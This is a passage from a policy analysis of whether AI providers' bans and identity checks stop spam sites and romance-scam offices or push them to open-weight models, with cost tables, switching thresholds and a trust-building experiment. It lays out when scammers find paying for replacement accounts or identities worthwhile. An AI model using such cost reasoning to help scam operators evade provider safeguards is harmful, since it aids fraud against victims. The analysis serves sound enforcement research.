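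Most of this money is spent running the office. In one division of about 300 people that the researchers examined, 87% did the scripted work of finding targets and winning their trust. If wages, housing and other expenses take 32 cents per request, 10 cents remain. Setup again costs $500, and the open-weight model's weaker writing reduces the scam's takings by 10%, or 4.2 cents per request.

| Cents per message | Spam site, commercial | Spam site, open-weight | Romance scam, commercial | Romance scam, open-weight |
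|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the AI model | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.072 |
| Replacement accounts | 0.026 | – | 0.026 | – |
| Setup | – | 0.5 | – | 0.05 |
| Income lost to lower quality | – | 0.1 | – | 4.2 |
| Total cost | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 4.3 |
| Income after other expenses | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

Both businesses start with the commercial model. The spam site switches away from it if an account costs more than about $6.90, or if the provider bans each 26-cent account before its 38th article. After switching, the site makes $1,250 on its 100,000 articles instead of about $1,914. The romance scam keeps using the commercial model even if accounts cost up to $43, or if the provider bans accounts after only seven messages.

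Bans alone don't stop either business. The romance scam would stop only if switching to the open-weight model cut its takings by nearly a quarter and using commercial models had also become too expensive.

### How much quality a scammer loses

The 10% quality loss is the least certain number in the romance scam case and matters more than any of the prices. If the open-weight model were just as good, the scammers would switch to it once an account cost about one dollar.

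Gressel and colleagues tested how well a commercial model could win people's trust. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted with two partners and weren't told that one was an AI agent. When each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, 46% agreed when the agent asked and 18% when the human did. The human partners were trained university staff with far less practice than real scammers, and installing an app is a much easier request to agree to than handing over savings. Still, the result suggests that scammers could lose a lot if they had no access to AI at all.

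Losing access to commercial AI would probably cost it much less. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now old. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best commercial ones, so a modern open-weight model might build trust just as well.

Distrust can also keep scammers away from open-weight models. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI used ChatGPT at work, and they reported strict instructions to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Running a Chinese model outside China would reduce that risk, but a manager might not know or believe this.

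### Why discounts keep some businesses on Claude

The fake dating apps are a third case. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, an average of at most 94 per person. If each person spent one dollar on coins, each message brought in about one cent.

Suppose the studio used Claude Haiku 4.5, with 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens per message. At the official price, two weeks of messages would have cost $5,900. The same work on DeepInfra's DeepSeek model would have cost about $1,700, so the studio could have saved $4,200 by switching, even without a ban.

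But it bought access through resellers. At the 70% to 90% discounts some Chinese resellers offer, the bill would fall to between $590 and $1,770, about the same as the open-weight price or less. Cheap resold access may keep some businesses on commercial models. A provider that shuts down its resellers could lose these customers even if it never identifies what they were doing.

### Which measures make operators stop

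A part-time spammer has less to spend. Suppose this person publishes 10,000 articles that earn half a cent each, or $50 in total, and would also need to pay $500 to set up an open-weight model. The table compares the three operators, assuming that accounts cost 26 cents and last 1,000 messages unless the row gives another figure.

| Measure | Part-time spammer | Spam site | Romance scam |
|---|---|---|---|
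| Ban after 100 messages | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Ban after 26 messages | Stops | Switches | Stays |
| Identity check that costs $30 to pass | Stops | Switches | Stays |
| Same identity check, with a ban after 100 messages | Stops | Switches | Switches |
| Same identity check at every commercial provider and hosted open-weight service | Stops | Stops | Stays |
| Banks or advertising companies halve the operator's takings | Stays | Stays | Stops |

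Detecting misuse ten times faster changes nobody's decision when accounts are this cheap. The identity check has more effect because each identity costs $30. The part-time spammer would need $300 worth of identities to earn $50. The spam site's operator would need $3,000 worth to earn $2,000, so he pays $750 to use the open-weight model instead. The romance scammers pay $30,000 for identities because switching would cost them about $43,000.

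The operators who do the most damage are therefore the hardest to deter. A provider could use bans to remove thousands of small spammers and report a large fall in misuse, while most of the money victims lose still goes to scam offices that can afford new accounts.

Small spammers are easy to deter only while they find open-weight models hard to set up. If someone gives the part-time spammer a working script that cuts the setup cost from $500 to $20, each article made with an open-weight model costs less than half a cent, and the spammer switches instead of stopping. Many spammers could also use a free website that runs an open-weight model.

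Checks by hosted services prevent the spam site from moving cheaply only if nearly every host runs them, since the site needs just one that doesn't. The operator could also buy a computer. If the machine and setup cost $2,500 and electricity is negligible, the purchase pays off after about 132,000 articles. The Vietnamese network with 355,296 posts would have passed that point long ago, and an operator who already owns a suitable laptop would reach it much sooner.

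Cutting off payments reduces v whichever model the operator uses. The romance scam takes in 42 cents per request and spends 32 on other things, so it would lose money if a bank blocked half of its payments and its other expenses stayed the same. A scam compound might cut those expenses by forcing its workers to accept longer hours or less pay. The spam site has so few expenses that it could survive on half its income, but an advertising company could reduce that income to zero by closing the site's account, until the site got a new one.

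### What the provider stops seeing

The formula accounts for how switching changes the operator's costs, but not for how it affects what investigators can learn. When a scam office leaves, the provider loses the office's prompts, staff reports and links to other accounts. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that once people can download a model, its developer can no longer see how they use it or trace misuse back to its source.

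The framework suggests that developers of open-weight models use abuse on comparable commercial models as an indirect sign of what people may be doing with downloaded ones. This sign becomes less useful if bans drive away the more capable misusers and leave mainly careless beginners.

If a banned user would quickly return, that could justify watching the account for a while before banning it. Suppose a scam office takes $2,000 a day from its victims. If an immediate ban would stop it for good, waiting a week allows another $14,000 in losses. If the office would be back the next day, an immediate ban prevents about $2,000 in losses, while a week of observation might let the provider find the office's other accounts or the bank that receives its money.

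But observation protects victims only if someone acts on what the provider learns. OpenAI's tip about a Cambodian network helped Meta link the network to a scam compound, which is a good reason to share information quickly. A provider that knowingly kept serving scammers without warning anyone would be harder to defend.

The formula leaves out another option that some operators have, which is to use trafficked workers instead of a model. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues in late 2024 and 2025 that trafficked labour was still cheaper than automating the conversations through an API, but prices have fallen since then. At Luna's price, all 2,400 requests in the example conversation would cost about 60 cents, though a full AI agent may need a better model and several requests for each reply. If bans make automation less reliable, a compound may keep more people working instead of closing.

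### The cost to honest customers

Enforcement also burdens honest customers. If the provider with a million accounts in the earlier detection example asked everyone for identification and 5% of the honest customers gave up, it would lose 49,950 of them. If it asked only the accounts its test had flagged, which included 9,990 honest ones, it would lose about 500 honest customers at the same rate.

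The provider can also offer an easier check to people without a passport, but sellers of false accounts will use it too.

### How much risk open-weight models add

Whether bans displace misuse depends partly on what open-weight models make possible. Researchers have usually debated this when considering whether developers should release such models at all. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that from closed models and older technology. They found too little research to estimate marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement on using this measure.

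Kapoor and Bommasani's framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. Applied to romance scams, they might look like this:

1. Define the threat. An office uses an open-weight model to translate messages and draft replies.
2. Estimate the risk without open-weight models. It is already high, because offices use ChatGPT and ran the same scams with human labour before that.
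3. Identify the existing defences. AI providers ban accounts, messaging apps remove scammers and banks block transfers.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. An office could keep working after AI providers ban it, but there is still no well-documented case of one switching models for this reason.
5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk. Messaging apps and banks can still act, but commercial AI providers can't.
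6. State what remains uncertain. Offices that have switched are the hardest to find.

On this evidence, the added risk looks small. Tse and colleagues also consider it minimal when an open-weight model only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) releases such models and benefits from this view, but the reasoning is sound for spam as long as spammers can still easily use commercial models.

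If commercial providers kept every spammer out, open-weight models would be the main reason AI spam continued, and their added risk would be much higher. A commercial provider can say that its bans achieve little because spammers would switch to Llama, and an open-weight developer can say that its release does little harm because spammers would otherwise use ChatGPT. Each can be right about its own decision, but together their decisions leave spammers with cheap access. In the example, the spam site stops only when both routes cost more than two cents.

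Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. Romance scammers, for example, are willing to pay for new commercial accounts because open-weight models work less well. A series of slightly better open-weight models could gradually close that gap, even if no single release made a noticeable difference.

The framework recommends light measures for models well below the frontier, which makes sense for risks like biological weapons. But a model small enough to run on a laptop can already fill a fake news site, so restricting only the most powerful releases would hardly affect content farms.

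### The case for strict enforcement

Strict enforcement can stop people with little money or skill, and there may be many of them. It also takes money from those who stay. In the example, the $30 identity check costs the romance scam $30,000, which it can't spend on hiring or advertising. Offices that distrust Chinese models or don't know how to set one up may keep paying for a long time.

The strongest objection is that these gains may not last. Once the spam site has paid its programmer, generating an article costs only 0.15 cents, less than the site earns from a single view, so it has no financial reason to publish less than before. The romance scammers pay for new identities only because of the assumed 10% quality loss, and they will be willing to pay less as open-weight models improve. The market may also adapt to identity checks by selling identities more cheaply.

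### The case that bans mostly move the harm

People who expect displacement can point out that hosted open-weight models now cost about as much as small commercial ones, so a business that can use either loses little by switching. After it leaves, the provider can't warn the business's victims or connect its accounts, and honest customers still have to pass the checks. On this view, a provider would often do more good by studying a scam office and sending what it finds to banks and messaging apps than by banning it.

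The main weakness of this argument is that low prices show only that operators could move. The insiders all used ChatGPT despite cheap alternatives, which suggests that habit and distrust may matter more to them than small price differences. Many of those who do move will choose a hosted service, which can still ban them and share information. A provider can also report an office to its victims' banks on the day it bans the office's accounts, so it doesn't have to choose between enforcement and sharing information.
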